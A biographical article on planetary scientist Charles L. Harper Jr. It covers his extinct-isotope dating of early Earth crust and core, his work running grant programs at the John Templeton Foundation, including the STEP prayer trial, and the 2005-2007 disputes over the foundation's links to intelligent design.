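# Charles L. Harper Jr.: from planetary science to the John Templeton Foundation

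## Education and research on the early Earth, to 1996

Charles L. Harper Jr. is an American planetary scientist who became executive director of the John Templeton Foundation in 1996 and later its senior vice president. Sir John Templeton, who made his fortune with international investment funds, set up the foundation in 1987 to support research where science meets religion. It had nearly $300 million in assets in 2000 and worked alongside two sister foundations of about the same size. Sir John also created the Templeton Prize, an annual award for work on spiritual questions. In the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Tough-minded, and Principled*, an interview from the early 2000s, Harper said it was ironic that most people knew the foundation for the Prize, because Sir John's own offices in the Bahamas, rather than the foundation, had run it for 27 years.

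### Training

Before turning to planetary science, Harper studied civil and geological engineering at Princeton. He spent his first years after college working on disaster relief and refugee affairs in Pakistan and Thailand, and as a counselor at an Oregon home for troubled boys that belonged to Youth for Christ, an evangelical organization.

At Balliol College, Oxford, he wrote a doctoral thesis on the nature of time in cosmology. *Charles Harper Jr*, a short biography on the website of the science and philosophy television series Closer To Truth, gives the degree's field as planetary science, though the topic sounds closer to philosophy or theoretical physics. Neither that biography nor the Philanthropy Roundtable's gives the thesis a title or a date, so it is hard to say how much of it carried over into his later research. He also took Oxford's Diploma in Theology. Among the religious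 teachers who shaped him, Harper singled out Princeton's chaplain, Ernest Gordon, and the English evangelical scholar John Stott, who in his words showed him "how to take what is good from fundamentalism" and leave the rest.

From 1988 to 1991 Harper held a National Research Council fellowship at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. He then worked at Harvard as a research scientist in the Department of Earth and Planetary Sciences and became an associate of the Harvard College Observatory. He also earned a certificate in management and administration from Harvard. According to Closer To Truth, he has published more than fifty research articles, some of them in *Nature*, *Science* and the *Astrophysical Journal*. Two findings from these years stand out, one about the Earth's first crust and one about its core, and other laboratories have since tested both.

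### Dating with isotopes that no longer exist

Harper worked with short-lived isotopes, radioactive forms of elements that were present when the solar system formed 4.57 billion years ago and have since decayed away. More familiar dating methods use isotopes that decay slowly enough to still be plentiful, such as those of uranium. *Recent progress and future prospects of the early solar system chronology* (Amelin and Yin, 2025) lists fifteen short-lived isotopes, with half-lives from about 100,000 to 100 million years.

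If an isotope has a half-life T, the fraction left after a time t is 2^(-t/T). Hafnium-182 has a half-life of about 9 million years, so the fraction left after 30 million years is 2^(-30/9), or about 10%, and after 60 million years it is about 1%. Samarium-146 has a half-life roughly ten times as long and takes some 500 million years to fall to a few percent.

Scientists can date an event with a radioactive "parent" element that has since disappeared by studying the "daughter" element it decayed into. Suppose that two parts of a planet start with the same mix of elements, and that an event then concentrates the parent in one part and the daughter in the other. Decay will then add more daughter atoms to the part rich in the parent than to the other part. Differentiation, the separation of a planet into layers such as core, mantle and crust, is such an event, because some elements dissolve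 easily in molten iron or molten rock and others do not.

Because the parent decays over time, an early separation leaves a large difference between the layers, while one after six or seven half-lives leaves almost none. The size of the difference therefore gives a date, provided that one also knows how much of the parent the solar system began with, which can be determined from meteorites, and how strongly the event separated the two elements.

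### The rock from Isua

Surviving crust from the early Archaean, the period that began about 4 billion years ago, makes up less than 1% of the present volume of the continents, and some geologists took this to mean that crust had hardly begun to form before then. Harper and the Harvard geochemist Stein Jacobsen argued in *Nature* that it began to form about half a billion years earlier. Their paper, *Evidence from coupled 147Sm–143Nd and 146Sm–142Nd systematics* (1992), was based on a single rock about 3.8 billion years old from Isua, in West Greenland.

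The argument uses two similar metals, samarium and neodymium. When mantle rock partly melts, both tend to go into the melt, neodymium more readily. The melt rises and hardens into crust, leaving behind mantle with a higher ratio of samarium to neodymium. Samarium-147 decays into neodymium-143 with a half-life of 106 billion years, so it is still decaying now. Samarium-146 decays into neodymium-142, with a half-life that Harper and Jacobsen took to be 103 million years. Mantle that has lost crust will develop a surplus of neodymium-143 whenever the loss happened, but a surplus of neodymium-142 only if the loss came before about 4.2 billion years ago. Any rock that later forms from that mantle will also contain the surplus.

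The Isua rock had 33 parts per million more neodymium-142 than ordinary terrestrial rock. It also had a surplus of neodymium-143, which earlier work had already found in rocks of this age. Neodymium-143 alone cannot date the separation, because a mild separation 4.5 billion years ago and a stronger one 4.2 billion years ago can produce the same amount. Harper and Jacobsen used both measurements to solve for the date and the ratio of samarium to neodymium in the leftover mantle, which put the separation between 4.44 and 4.54 billion years ago. They attributed it to the extraction of a primordial crust, much older than the Isua rock, that has since vanished.

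Harper told the magazine *Discover* in 1992 that the anomaly probably would not have survived if plate tectonics had been stirring crust back into the mantle from the beginning. He thought the young Earth may have looked more like Mars or the Moon, with crust building up slowly around isolated volcanoes while meteorites kept smashing it.

By 1994 the two were working on three such methods at once. Harper and Jacobsen, in *Extinct radionuclide decay signatures and mantle evolution*, a short paper for a conference in Edinburgh, set the Isua rock beside two lunar basalts and found that the separations behind both dated to 4.47 billion years ago, which would mean that the Earth and Moon had formed within 100 million years. Harper also applied the samarium method to Martian meteorites, and concluded there, and in a 1995 paper in *Science* with Laurence Nyquist and others, that Mars had come together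 quickly, by about 4.54 billion years ago. (The third method, based on the fission of plutonium-244, was more of a hope: the expected effects were only 3 to 10 parts per million.)

### Doubts, and a partial vindication

Other geochemists were unconvinced. Several groups looked for the same excess in other rocks of similar age and found normal neodymium, with a precision of about 20 parts per million, according to *Early Silicate Earth Differentiation* (2011), a history of the subject by Caro, who made many of the later measurements. Because these groups tested different rocks, their findings did not refute the Isua result, but they left it without independent confirmation.

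Sharma, Papanastassiou and colleagues ran a more thorough test in *The issue of the terrestrial record of 146Sm* (1996). They used the same model of mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, to measure standards with known excesses of 0, 30 and 57 parts per million, but it could not reliably tell them apart. Moving the filament that held the sample, or refocusing the ion beam, shifted the result by up to 60 parts per million, nearly twice the effect in dispute, and the team found no way to rule out such shifts in advance. Within a narrow range of settings, they saw "strong hints" of an excess in two Isua rocks, one of them Harper's own sample. But they could not match the precision Harper and Jacobsen had reported or get the same result regularly.

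Progress required a better instrument. In 2003 Guillaume Caro's group in Paris found an excess of 15 ± 4 parts per million in seven sedimentary rocks from Isua. Caro, Bourdon and colleagues (2004), in *146Sm - 142Nd constraints on the evolution of the Hadean mantle*, then reported excesses of 8 to 15 parts per million, with a precision of 2 parts per million, in every type of rock they tested from Isua and the nearby Amitsôq gneisses. Rocks of comparable age from Barberton in South Africa and Acasta in Canada showed none.

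This confirms the general claim, but later measurements found no excess in Harper's own rock. Dimitri Papanastassiou's group remeasured it in 2003, again with a new instrument, and saw no excess at a precision of 10 parts per million. Sharma and Chen (2004), in *Early Earth differentiation using the coupled 146Sm-142Nd and 147Sm-143Nd*, also found no excess in Harper's sample or in three others from Isua, but they did find one of 17 parts per million in a fifth. The lack of an excess in Harper's sample puzzled them, because one of the rocks in which Caro's group had seen an excess apparently came from the same outcrop. The instrumental shifts that Sharma had documented in 1996 were easily large enough that they could explain the original 33 parts per million. Harper and Jacobsen seem to have been right about West Greenland, even though their measurement of this rock was wrong.

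The estimated date has also changed. *High-precision 142Nd/144Nd measurements in terrestrial rocks* (2006), also from Caro's group, put the separation at 50 to 200 million years after the solar system formed, which covers nearly all of the 1992 estimate. Caro later narrowed it to between 4.39 and 4.42 billion years ago, slightly later than Harper and Jacobsen's range. The change came largely from dropping the old assumption that the whole Earth has the same ratio of samarium to neodymium as chondrites, the primitive stony meteorites that geochemists use as a baseline.

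The cause of the separation is still unsettled. It may have been the extraction of crust, the explanation given in the 1992 paper, or the mantle may have formed layers as a global magma ocean froze after the giant impact that made the Moon. Harper and Jacobsen raised the magma ocean explanation in 1994, and Caro calls it plausible but speculative.

### Tungsten and the Earth's core

The samarium method cannot date the core's formation, because neither samarium nor neodymium dissolves in molten iron. Hafnium and tungsten work much better, because hafnium stays in rock while much of the tungsten dissolves in iron and sinks with it. Hafnium-182 decays into tungsten-182. If the core formed while hafnium-182 was still abundant, the mantle kept plenty of hafnium but little tungsten, and its tungsten should now contain a surplus of tungsten-182.

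Nobody can sample the Earth's core, but iron meteorites are thought to be pieces of the cores of small bodies that broke up long ago. They contain essentially no hafnium, so their tungsten has not changed since the metal separated, very early on. Tungsten from the rocky part of the Earth is easy to get, for example from a light bulb (*Isotope Ratio Measurements Firm Up Knowledge of Earth's Formation*, *Physics Today*, 2003). In 1991 Harper and two co-authors first compared the two kinds of tungsten, using large samples of an iron meteorite called Toluca. A clear result came only in 1996, when Harper and Jacobsen reported in *Evidence for 182Hf in the early solar system* that Toluca had about four parts in ten thousand less tungsten-182 than the terrestrial standard.

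Harper and Jacobsen took this as a surplus of tungsten-182 in the Earth, and as evidence that the young solar system had contained live hafnium-182. One other possible explanation was that cosmic rays had destroyed tungsten-182 in the meteorite while it was in space. Calculations indicated that this effect was more than six times too small to explain the result, but they did not consider the question settled.

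Part of the Earth's surplus relative to Toluca would have developed even if the Earth had never formed a core, because ordinary planetary material contains some hafnium and Toluca's metal does not, so only the rest could help date the core. Harper and Jacobsen concluded that if the solar system had started with fewer than two atoms of hafnium-182 for every ten thousand of the stable hafnium-180, part of the surplus must have grown in the Earth's mantle after the iron had begun to sink. They saw hints that the Earth had formed faster than the standard models allowed, but said that other interpretations were possible.

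Chondrites could show whether the Earth's mantle had a surplus of tungsten-182, because they never separated into metal and rock on a large scale. Der-Chuen Lee and Alex Halliday, then at the University of Michigan, made the first measurements in the mid-1990s and found essentially the same tungsten isotope composition in carbonaceous chondrites as in the Earth's rocks. On that evidence the mantle had no surplus, so the hafnium-182, which decays into tungsten-182, must have been gone before the core formed. They concluded that the core formed at least 50 million years after the birth of the solar system, unless the Earth had grown very slowly.

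The reasoning was sound, but the measurements were inaccurate. In 2002 three teams, one of which included Jacobsen, independently found that chondrites have about two parts in ten thousand less tungsten-182 than the Earth's mantle and crust. In August of that year Halliday announced that his own new measurements agreed with theirs, *Physics Today* reported.

The revised date can be calculated from figures in *The Hf-W Isotopic System and the Origin of the Earth and Moon* (Jacobsen 2005). The decay of hafnium-182 raised the tungsten-182 in chondrites by about 1.55 parts in ten thousand. The Earth's mantle has about 13 times as much hafnium relative to tungsten as chondrites do. If the core had formed at the very beginning, the mantle would now have more tungsten-182 than chondrites by 12 times 1.55, or 18.6 parts in ten thousand. The measured excess is 1.9, about a tenth of that, so about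 a tenth of the hafnium-182 was left when the core separated. Since hafnium-182 has a half-life of 9 million years, the core separated some 30 million years after the start.

This assumes that the whole core formed at once, with metal and rock fully exchanging their tungsten. A core that grew along with the planet gives a different answer, and the Harvard team put the average age of the core's material at 11 million years after the start. The starting amount of hafnium-182 was about one atom for every ten thousand of hafnium-180, well below the limit Harper and Jacobsen had set in 1996, so their conditional argument held. By Jacobsen's figures, more than half of the difference between the Earth and the earliest metal developed in the Earth's mantle. Jacobsen also wrote that the magma-ocean model in the 1996 paper had become the most relevant for interpreting the tungsten evidence. He was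 not a disinterested judge, since he had helped to build the model, but the measurements behind the 2002 revision came from three separate groups. By 2002, Harper had been at the foundation for six years.

### Both methods today

According to Amelin and Yin, hafnium-tungsten is now one of the three standard short-lived clocks, along with aluminum-magnesium and manganese-chromium. Laboratories have measured the half-life of hafnium-182 at 8.90 million years, with an uncertainty of about 1%, and there is no direct evidence that its abundance varied across the young solar system. Dates for the formation of planetary cores still depend on the model used. In a 1996 paper in the *Astrophysical Journal*, Harper also argued that niobium-92 was present in the early solar system and could be used as a clock, but Amelin and Yin rank it among the secondary methods and see growing evidence that it was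 unevenly distributed.

Johnson-Groh (2025) describes in *Measuring the Elusive Half-Life of Samarium-146* how researchers still regularly use samarium-146 to date the crusts of the Earth, Moon and Mars. Its half-life, however, has no accepted value. Harper used the traditional figure of 103 million years. A team announced a figure of 68 million years in 2012 but retracted it in 2023, citing a likely flaw in the chemical preparation. Between those years, a scientific task group advised researchers to calculate every date twice.

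Chiera, Sprung and colleagues (2024), in *The 146Sm half-life re-measured*, extracted samarium-146 from the radioactive waste of a Swiss accelerator and measured a half-life of 92.0 million years, give or take 2.6 million. The calculation can be checked by hand with figures from *Uniquely precise*, the Paul Scherrer Institute's own account, which gives 6.28 × 10^13 atoms and almost 54 decays an hour. Multiplying the number of atoms by the natural logarithm of 2 and dividing by the hourly decays gives the half-life in hours, which converts to 92 million years. But Kavner (2025), in *Measurement of the 146Sm Half-Life with Absolute Decay Counting*, embedded a sample in gold foil, measured the heat of its decays, and got 86 million years, with an uncertainty of only 0.6 million.

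In *Self-Consistent Microscopic Description of the 146Sm Half-Life for Early Solar System Chronology* (November 2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues instead calculated the half-life from nuclear theory and obtained 75.1 million years. When they tested the corrected method on six neighboring isotopes, it came within a factor of 1.2 of the measured values. That is good for a calculation of this kind, but the same margin around 75 gives a range of about 63 to 90 million years, which does not exclude Kavner's number. Comparisons with other clocks in meteorites and lunar rocks still favor 102 or 103 million years. The two recent direct counts are probably the best guide for now, and they suggest that the traditional figure is too long.

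The choice of half-life matters because, for a given starting amount of samarium-146, every interval on this clock scales with it. Tang and colleagues give the example of an ancient belt of rock at Nuvvuagittuq, in northern Quebec, whose source formed about 2.8 half-lives after the solar system. That is 213 million years with their half-life, 243 million with one of 85.8 million years, and 292 million with the traditional one. For the freezing of the Moon's magma ocean, the shortest and longest of these half-lives give dates about 65 million years apart.

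## Running the John Templeton Foundation: grants, the Prize and edited books

Harper became executive director in 1996, a year after Sir John's son, the surgeon John "Jack" Templeton Jr., gave up medicine to work full time as the foundation's president. Sir John still controlled much of the spending. Around 2000, grants of more than $50,000 needed his approval, according to Christianity Today's *The $1 Billion Handoff*, and by 2005 that threshold had risen to $2 million. Jack said his father still sent him two faxes a day, "like orders from the admiral".

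Harper largely handled the foundation's science work. *Wired* reported in 1999 that he ran the review of scientific proposals and the award of grants, and that applicants did not have to hold or state any religious belief. He was also senior vice president, a title he seems to have received after June 2003, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Donor's Divine Intervention* listed him only as executive director. Closer To Truth lists both posts without years, and neither source explains how the two jobs differed.

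The foundation and its two sister organizations together had about $1 billion at the start of the decade. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put their combined assets at about $700 million in 2003, perhaps because share prices had fallen. In late 2004 Sir John gave another $550 million, which more than doubled the foundation's own assets.

### Judging gifts by their results

Harper set out his view of philanthropy in the interview with *Philanthropy* magazine, which the Philanthropy Roundtable's index dates to February 1, 2003. He mainly criticized sentimentality, by which he meant the idea that a gift needs only a pure intention. He objected to donors who did not care whether a grant had worked, or what they could learn if it had failed, not to feeling itself. The bottom line forces businesses to innovate, and he thought foundations had to find a similar rigor, asking whether each project works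 "well, badly, or somewhere in the middle".

He also criticized what he called "our crowd" philanthropy, in which rich people pay for cocktail parties, celebratory dinners and the opera. He found it frivolous and essentially self-serving, though he was uneasy about saying so. He enjoyed opera himself, and he counted the eccentricity of donors among the glories of philanthropy, so he accepted that no single standard could apply to everyone. His standard was for foundations that had chosen to work like entrepreneurs, as Sir John had asked his own foundation to do.

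By that standard, he told the Philanthropy Roundtable, his own foundation had reached "maybe one-quarter of 1 percent of its potential", and he had warned the trustees that it was not even beginning to be successful. It had worked on a large scale for only eight or nine years, and he thought it "somewhat bizarre" to expect to change academics' minds so quickly. Part of the trouble was finding people. He said theologians were vital, but few of them knew science well, and science is so complex that people have to start learning it young.

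The quarter of 1% was a figure of speech, since nobody had defined the foundation's potential. The comparison with business is difficult because a company can count its profits, while a foundation that wants to change how scholars think about religion first has to decide what would count as a result.

### The humble approach

The foundation's motto, "How little we know, how eager to learn", came from Sir John and sums up what he called the humble approach. Harper explained that a squirrel wouldn't get very far with algebra or astronomy because its reality has limits, and that ours may have limits too. He was arguing against both religious people who believe they already know everything and scientists who want to reduce reality to "nothing but" something simpler. He called the humble approach an attitude rather than a method, and above all a hope that bold investment might turn up big surprises.

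The squirrel comparison supports the first half of the motto better than the second. Squirrels can't learn algebra, and if people are similarly limited on the deepest questions, grants will not get them much further. Hoping for surprises requires assuming, as Sir John did, that a good part of what people don't know is within their reach. One of the foundation's governing documents, quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, puts human knowledge of spiritual reality at less than 1% and compares it with knowledge of the cosmos before Copernicus, which astronomers went on to expand greatly.

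Sir John also thought religion was undervalued. He had made his money by buying what other investors were afraid of, and according to The Fortnightly Review, he saw religion the same way. Knowledge had advanced quickly in nearly every field for a century while spirituality had not advanced at all, so he thought a little money could do a lot. He was humble enough to think people knew less than 1% of the subject, but his own beliefs about it were fairly definite. Jordan, in *The Theological Significance of the History of Science*, finds that his support for the field rested partly on a conviction that science was at last showing how God relates to nature. On this view, the old mechanical picture of the world implied a distant God, and the newer discoveries of complexity and unpredictability imply a God who is intimately involved.

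Harper explained the humble approach to the public. Mary Ann Meyers, a senior fellow at the foundation, headed the Humble Approach Initiative, which brought scientists, philosophers and theologians together in symposia, according to the Berkley Center's *Mary Ann Meyers*.

### Guarding the donor's wishes

Sir John believed that large foundations such as Ford and MacArthur had lost any clear purpose, and he set up an unusual system to prevent this at his own. Every five years, three outside reviewers chosen by the trustees examine the foundation's grants. If they find that the grants have strayed from his instructions, the officers have one year to correct the problem. If the officers fail, the trustees replace them.

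Christianity Today gave a stricter version in 2005, in which Jack Templeton and his top two people would be dismissed if more than 9% of grants went to causes that Sir John had not intended. Harper would presumably have been one of the two. He described the system as complex and serious, with lawyers ruling on the reviewers' reports, but he didn't seem to resent it, saying, "It's liberating to have a focus."

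The officers must also read Sir John's books, and the trustees must reread the charter and bylaws every year. Jack Templeton had to retire at 78. If a government tries to interfere, the foundation can move its assets to its sister foundations in the Cayman Islands and the Turks and Caicos Islands. Melissa Berman, the president of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that such a detailed plan was very rare. She thought it was useful for donors to leave instructions in their own voice, but she had also seen problems when they defined their legacy too narrowly.

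These reviews test whether a grant fits the charter, not whether it achieved anything, so a useless study of spiritual love would pass but a brilliant study of liver cancer would not. Harper wanted the foundation to judge its grants by results, but none of these accounts describes a penalty for grants that fit the charter and achieved nothing.

### Grants by competition

In 2001 the foundation received 463 proposals and made 124 grants. It ran its larger programs as competitions, in which it announced a topic, invited scholars to submit proposals and had a panel of judges choose among them. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Dr. Jack Templeton*, a 2006 interview, Jack Templeton said that this made the choice more objective and raised the quality of the work, provided that the announcement was clear and the judges were first-class. Because his father disliked large internal bureaucracies, the foundation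 looked for universities and other outside bodies to run the programs. It often struggled to find them, because people who were good at the subject tended not to want to do the administration.

Harper described two of these programs in 2003. One would soon distribute about $2 million for research on spiritual transformation, meaning drastic changes in people's lives, and had drawn interest from neuroscientists, social scientists and people who wanted to study meditation. The other was a program of roughly $10 million on "unlimited love", the altruistic and spiritual love that the Greeks called agape. It had received more than 400 serious applications and had just made its first awards, worth $1.8 million. The $10 million probably included the $8.2 million that the foundation gave to establish an Institute for Research on Unlimited Love.

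Other officers had their own programs. Kimon Sargeant, the vice president for human sciences, developed a nearly $4 million competition for research on the economic and social consequences of religion, according to Boston University's *Kimon Sargeant*. He also helped launch a $9 million prize program to encourage people to "give back" in retirement.

Jack Templeton's best example of the success of such programs was forgiveness research. He said that when the foundation first held a competition on forgiveness, scholars cited work on the subject only a few times a year, and that nine years later they cited it several hundred times a year. The increase shows that the money drew attention to the topic, but it would have done so whether or not forgiveness helps anyone. Templeton also said that the field now sustained itself. If he was right, that is better evidence, because it means scholars found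 the subject worth pursuing without the foundation's help.

### A trial of prayer

The foundation also paid for most of a large medical trial in which the researchers stated in advance how big an effect they hoped to find. Herbert Benson, a Harvard cardiologist, proposed the trial in 1997 and led it. Nothing suggests that Harper helped run it, but it began early in his time as executive director, and it tested a religious claim about as rigorously as anyone could ask.

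Four earlier trials with heart patients had tested the claim that intercessory prayer, or prayer on behalf of someone else, helps the sick. Two found a benefit and two did not. In *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006) wanted to separate the effect of prayer from the effect of knowing about it. Between 1998 and 2000 they enrolled 1,802 patients at six American hospitals who were about to have coronary bypass surgery, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Patients in two groups learned from sealed envelopes only that they might or might not receive prayers, and those in the third learned that they would.

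Two Catholic groups and one Protestant group prayed for 14 days, starting the night before each operation. They had only the patient's first name and last initial, and they added a fixed request for a quick recovery without complications to their usual prayers. The staff who recorded the complications did not know which study group a patient was in.

| What the patients knew | Prayed for by the volunteers | Patients | Any complication within 30 days |
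|---|---|---|---|
| They might or might not be prayed for | Yes | 604 | 315 (52%) |
| They might or might not be prayed for | No | 597 | 304 (51%) |
| They would be prayed for | Yes | 601 | 352 (59%) |

The team expected complications in about 50% of patients without prayer, and designed the trial to detect a fall to 40% with prayer and to 30% among patients who also knew they were being prayed for. Prayer itself made no visible difference. The margin of error runs from 8% fewer complications to 15% more, so the trial could not exclude a small effect, but it ruled out a benefit close to the size the team was looking for.

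The 59% is the figure that people remember, but the excess of complications may well be due to chance. Benson and colleagues had no clear explanation for it and said that it might be a chance finding. Some people have supposed that knowing about the prayers frightened the patients. However, the team had set a stricter threshold for significance than usual because it was making two comparisons, and the result fell right on it. The same patients also had fewer *major* complications than those who were prayed for without knowing it, 14% against 18%.

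The trial also left out much of what believers mean by prayer. The volunteers usually talk with the patient or the family and choose their own words, but in this trial they could do neither. More than nine in ten patients in every group expected friends, relatives or their congregations to pray for them anyway. So the trial tested whether two weeks of prayer by strangers adds anything to the prayers most patients already have.

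An essay on the John Templeton Foundation's website says that the foundation contributed $2.4 million to the trial. Scientific American gives that sum as the cost of the whole trial, and one of the hospital groups paid for its own site, so the foundation's share may have been slightly smaller. The foundation accepted the trial's clear result, though it was probably not the one it had hoped for. A statement quoted in Fractalog's blog post *Scientific Methodology vs. Prayer* called the null results "clear and definitive", in contrast to an earlier study that had found a benefit.

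The trial met Harper's demand for rigor about as well as any grant could, but that did not settle whether its question was worth $2.4 million. The psychologist David Myers, himself a believer, recalls in *Arm Twisting With the Almighty* that he put a statement on record in 1997 explaining why people of faith should expect the trial to find nothing. The essay on the foundation's website now makes much the same argument, saying that even a positive result would have had no scientific explanation and that both Moses and Jesus warned against putting God to the test. The essay also compares the 59% with patients who received no prayer, when the right comparison is with those who were prayed for without knowing it. However, a 2007 review of ten trials found the evidence promising enough to justify more of them.

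### The Templeton Prize

The Reverend Wilbert Forker directed the Templeton Prize from Sir John's Bahamas office until he retired around 2000, and Sir John then made various changes. In 2003 Harper still said of the Prize that "we don't actually run it", but a few months later The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote that the foundation "oversees" it. The two accounts may describe different stages of a handover, or the newspaper may have missed a distinction that mattered mainly to insiders.

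Early winners of the Prize included Mother Teresa and Billy Graham, but by 2003 the recent winners had been scientists and academics. In 2001 Sir John changed "Progress in Religion" in the Prize's name to "Progress Toward Research or Discoveries about Spiritual Realities", which is closer to the foundation's own program. The Prize was worth $1.1 million in 2003 and $1.5 million in 2005.

Closer To Truth's biography of Harper lists no post at the Prize. Another Harper, the historian Susan Billington Harper, was the Prize's executive director when it still had its old name, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Susan Billington Harper*.

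### Edited books

Harper also edited or co-edited at least six collections of essays, several of them to mark an anniversary. *Science and Ultimate Reality* (2004), which he edited with the cosmologist John Barrow and the physicist Paul Davies, marked the ninetieth birthday of the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. It covered the kind of questions Wheeler liked to ask, such as why the world obeys quantum mechanics and whether information is more basic than matter. Max Tegmark contributed an essay on parallel universes, and Anton Zeilinger wrote one on the origin of the quantum. Harper later helped to edit *Kurt Gödel and the Foundations of Mathematics* (2011), a similar volume for the logician's centenary.

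*Spiritual Information* (2005), which Harper edited alone, collected a hundred short essays on science and religion for Sir John's ninetieth birthday. Of the edited books, it was the closest to the foundation's concerns.

In *Fitness of the Cosmos for Life* (2007), Harper and his co-editors revisited a 1913 book by the Harvard biochemist Lawrence Henderson, who argued that water and carbon compounds are remarkably well suited to life. Physicists have long debated whether the constants of nature are "fine-tuned" for life, meaning that life could not exist if they were slightly different. The contributors asked whether anything similar holds in chemistry and biology. Harper also co-edited *Water and Life* (2010), which looked more closely at the unusual properties of water.

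*Visions of Discovery* (2010) honored Charles Townes, one of the inventors of the laser, and covered physics, cosmology and consciousness. Some of the people connected with the books also won the Templeton Prize, including Davies in 1995, Townes in 2005 and Barrow in 2006.

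## Disputes over intelligent design and the foundation's influence, 2005 to 2007

In November 2005 Harper defended the foundation against the charge that it had helped build the intelligent design movement. Intelligent design is the claim that a designing intelligence explains some features of living things better than evolution does. Unlike older forms of creationism, it does not require a literal reading of the Bible. The movement is based mainly at the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle.

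### The Wall Street Journal article

The charge came from Daniel Golden, whose front-page article in The Wall Street Journal on November 14 also ran that day as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Some college classes questioning evolution take hold* (2005). Golden visited a seminar at Iowa State University where the professor compared living cells to a mousetrap. Take away the spring or the hammer and the trap catches nothing, so, the argument goes, evolution could not have built such a machine one part at a time. (The usual reply is that an incomplete machine can still be good for something. The biologist Kenneth Miller makes this point about the flagellum, the tiny motor that some bacteria swim with.)

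Golden wrote that evangelical professors had started most courses of this kind, often with money from the foundation, which had "fostered the movement's growth" with grants of $10,000 and up. Between 1994 and 2002 the foundation had paid for nearly 800 courses, several of them on intelligent design. It had also supported research by two prominent advocates, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the Iowa State astronomer Guillermo Gonzalez. Gonzalez received $58,000 over three years and co-wrote a book that inferred a designer from the Earth's position in the cosmos.

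Foundation staff told Golden that intelligent design had produced less research than they had hoped. Paul Wason, the director of science and religion programs, said Sir John thought the whole creation-evolution argument "a waste of time". Still, the staff were reluctant to dismiss intelligent design entirely, partly because its popularity might help them persuade evangelical Christians to take up careers in science.

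### Harper's statement

Harper had posted a reply to the mailing lists by 11:05 that morning. In *Intelligent Design* (2005), an official statement that he said had taken an hour to put together, he called the article false and "scandalous". He wrote that the foundation had given tens of millions of dollars to academics who were critical of intelligent design, and that very probably more than nineteen times out of twenty its money had gone to critics of the movement rather than supporters. He invited any honest scholar or reporter to check. His main example was a program at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that the foundation had funded for almost a decade. The program devoted much of its effort to telling the public how weak the case for intelligent design was.

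Harper did not deny that some supporters of intelligent design had won grants. Independent expert panels judged the proposals, and the foundation would not overrule a panel's approval because of the applicant's opinions. Doing so would be blacklisting, which he considered unethical in academic life. Grant winners were free to argue as they liked.

Golden's figures are consistent with the nineteen in twenty. One course in twenty would be about 40 of the 800, and he counted only "several" on intelligent design. But Harper was writing about the balance of the foundation's spending, while Golden was writing about what the grants had done for a small movement. A few grants might have helped that movement a good deal even if they were a very small share of the foundation's budget. Harper also did not explain how he had classified the many grants, such as those for forgiveness research, that had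 nothing to do with evolution.

Some of Harper's evidence was weaker than it looked. He noted that the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould had backed the AAAS program as the association's president. Post-Darwinist's *Catholic teaching on the origin of the universe* (2005), a blog post supporting intelligent design, responded by quoting a passage in which Gould mocked the foundation for spending "1.4 million bucks" on a conference about science and the spiritual quest. The passage does not refute Harper, who had claimed only that Gould supported the program, but it does show that Gould was critical of the foundation.

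According to a reader who quoted it in a comment on Woit's *Templeton on ID*, a longer version of the statement also praised intelligent design scholars for criticizing philosophers who present evolution as a scientific foundation for atheism, and for recalling how Nazi intellectuals had abused evolutionary biology. The reader took this as an endorsement. Another pointed out that one can see merit in a movement's complaints without accepting its theory, which seems the fairer reading.

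The statement persuaded at least some opponents of intelligent design. In *Templeton Foundation and Santorum Losing Faith in ID?* (2005), a contributor to The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolution, had welcomed Golden's article as a sign that the foundation was losing faith in the movement. The contributor apologized in an update to the post, since the foundation seemed never to have had faith in the movement.

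### "They never came in"

Three weeks later Harper gave a somewhat different account. Laurie Goodstein reported in The New York Times on December 4 that the foundation had made a few grants for conferences and courses to debate intelligent design, and had then asked its proponents to propose actual research. "They never came in," Harper told her, in remarks that The Panda's Thumb's *NY Times on ID's Difficulties* reproduced. He said he had been skeptical from the beginning, while other officials were intrigued at first and later grew disillusioned. He added that "the intelligent design people don't come out very well" in rigor and intellectual seriousness when scientists review their work.

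This is more candid than the November 14 statement because it acknowledges that people inside the foundation had once been interested in the idea. It also fits what the staff had told Golden about their disappointed hopes.

Dembski replied on his blog the next day. He said he knew "for a fact" that the Discovery Institute had tried to interest the foundation in basic research of a kind that leading journals would publish, and that the foundation had ended the discussion before anyone could present a proposal. When readers asked what research he meant, he named Douglas Axe's work on enzymes. The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski on Templeton and ID Research* (2005) disputed that Axe's results support intelligent design, but this doesn't settle who ended the talks.

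Harper and Dembski agreed that no proposal arrived but disagreed about why. If Dembski was right, Harper's remark was literally true but misleading, because it left out that the foundation had turned people away before they could apply. Harper did not say when the invitation was made or who received it, and Dembski offered no letters or names from the foundation's side.

### The missing book

The argument resumed in early 2007. Pamela Thompson, the foundation's vice president for communications, wrote to the Los Angeles Times to deny that the foundation had been an early supporter of the intelligent design movement. She said it had given grants to scientists "who have gone on to identify themselves" with intelligent design, according to the letter as reprinted in *Templeton Foundation Bashes Intelligent Design* (Meert, 2007). Harper had made a similar point in a letter to The Wall Street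 Journal, writing that four recipients appeared to have gone public with their views only after receiving their grants, according to The Christian Century's *Templeton Foundation fights ID tag* (2006).

On February 27, 2007, Joseph Campana of ResearchID.org posted a report on a wiki arguing that the foundation supported intelligent design, or at least once had, contrary to what Harper had told the press. Dembski took up the argument and published his own successful grant proposal. *The IDers Who Went Up a Molehill and Came Down a Mountain* (2007), published on The Panda's Thumb, argued that Campana had found only one minor misstatement in Goodstein's article and was using it to distract from the real issue.

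William Grassie then gave his account in the Metanexus Institute's *The Case of the Missing Book*. Grassie had founded the institute, and he managed the grant program for the foundation in 1998 and 1999. Sir John had asked for the program himself, and one of its three topics was "Evidence of Purpose". About 400 people sent letters of intent in January 1999, and 28 were invited to submit full proposals. In September seven won grants of $100,000 each. The foundation took no part in the judging. The judges were the physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne, Philip Hefner of the journal *Zygon*, and Lawrence Sullivan, who directed a center on world religions at Harvard.

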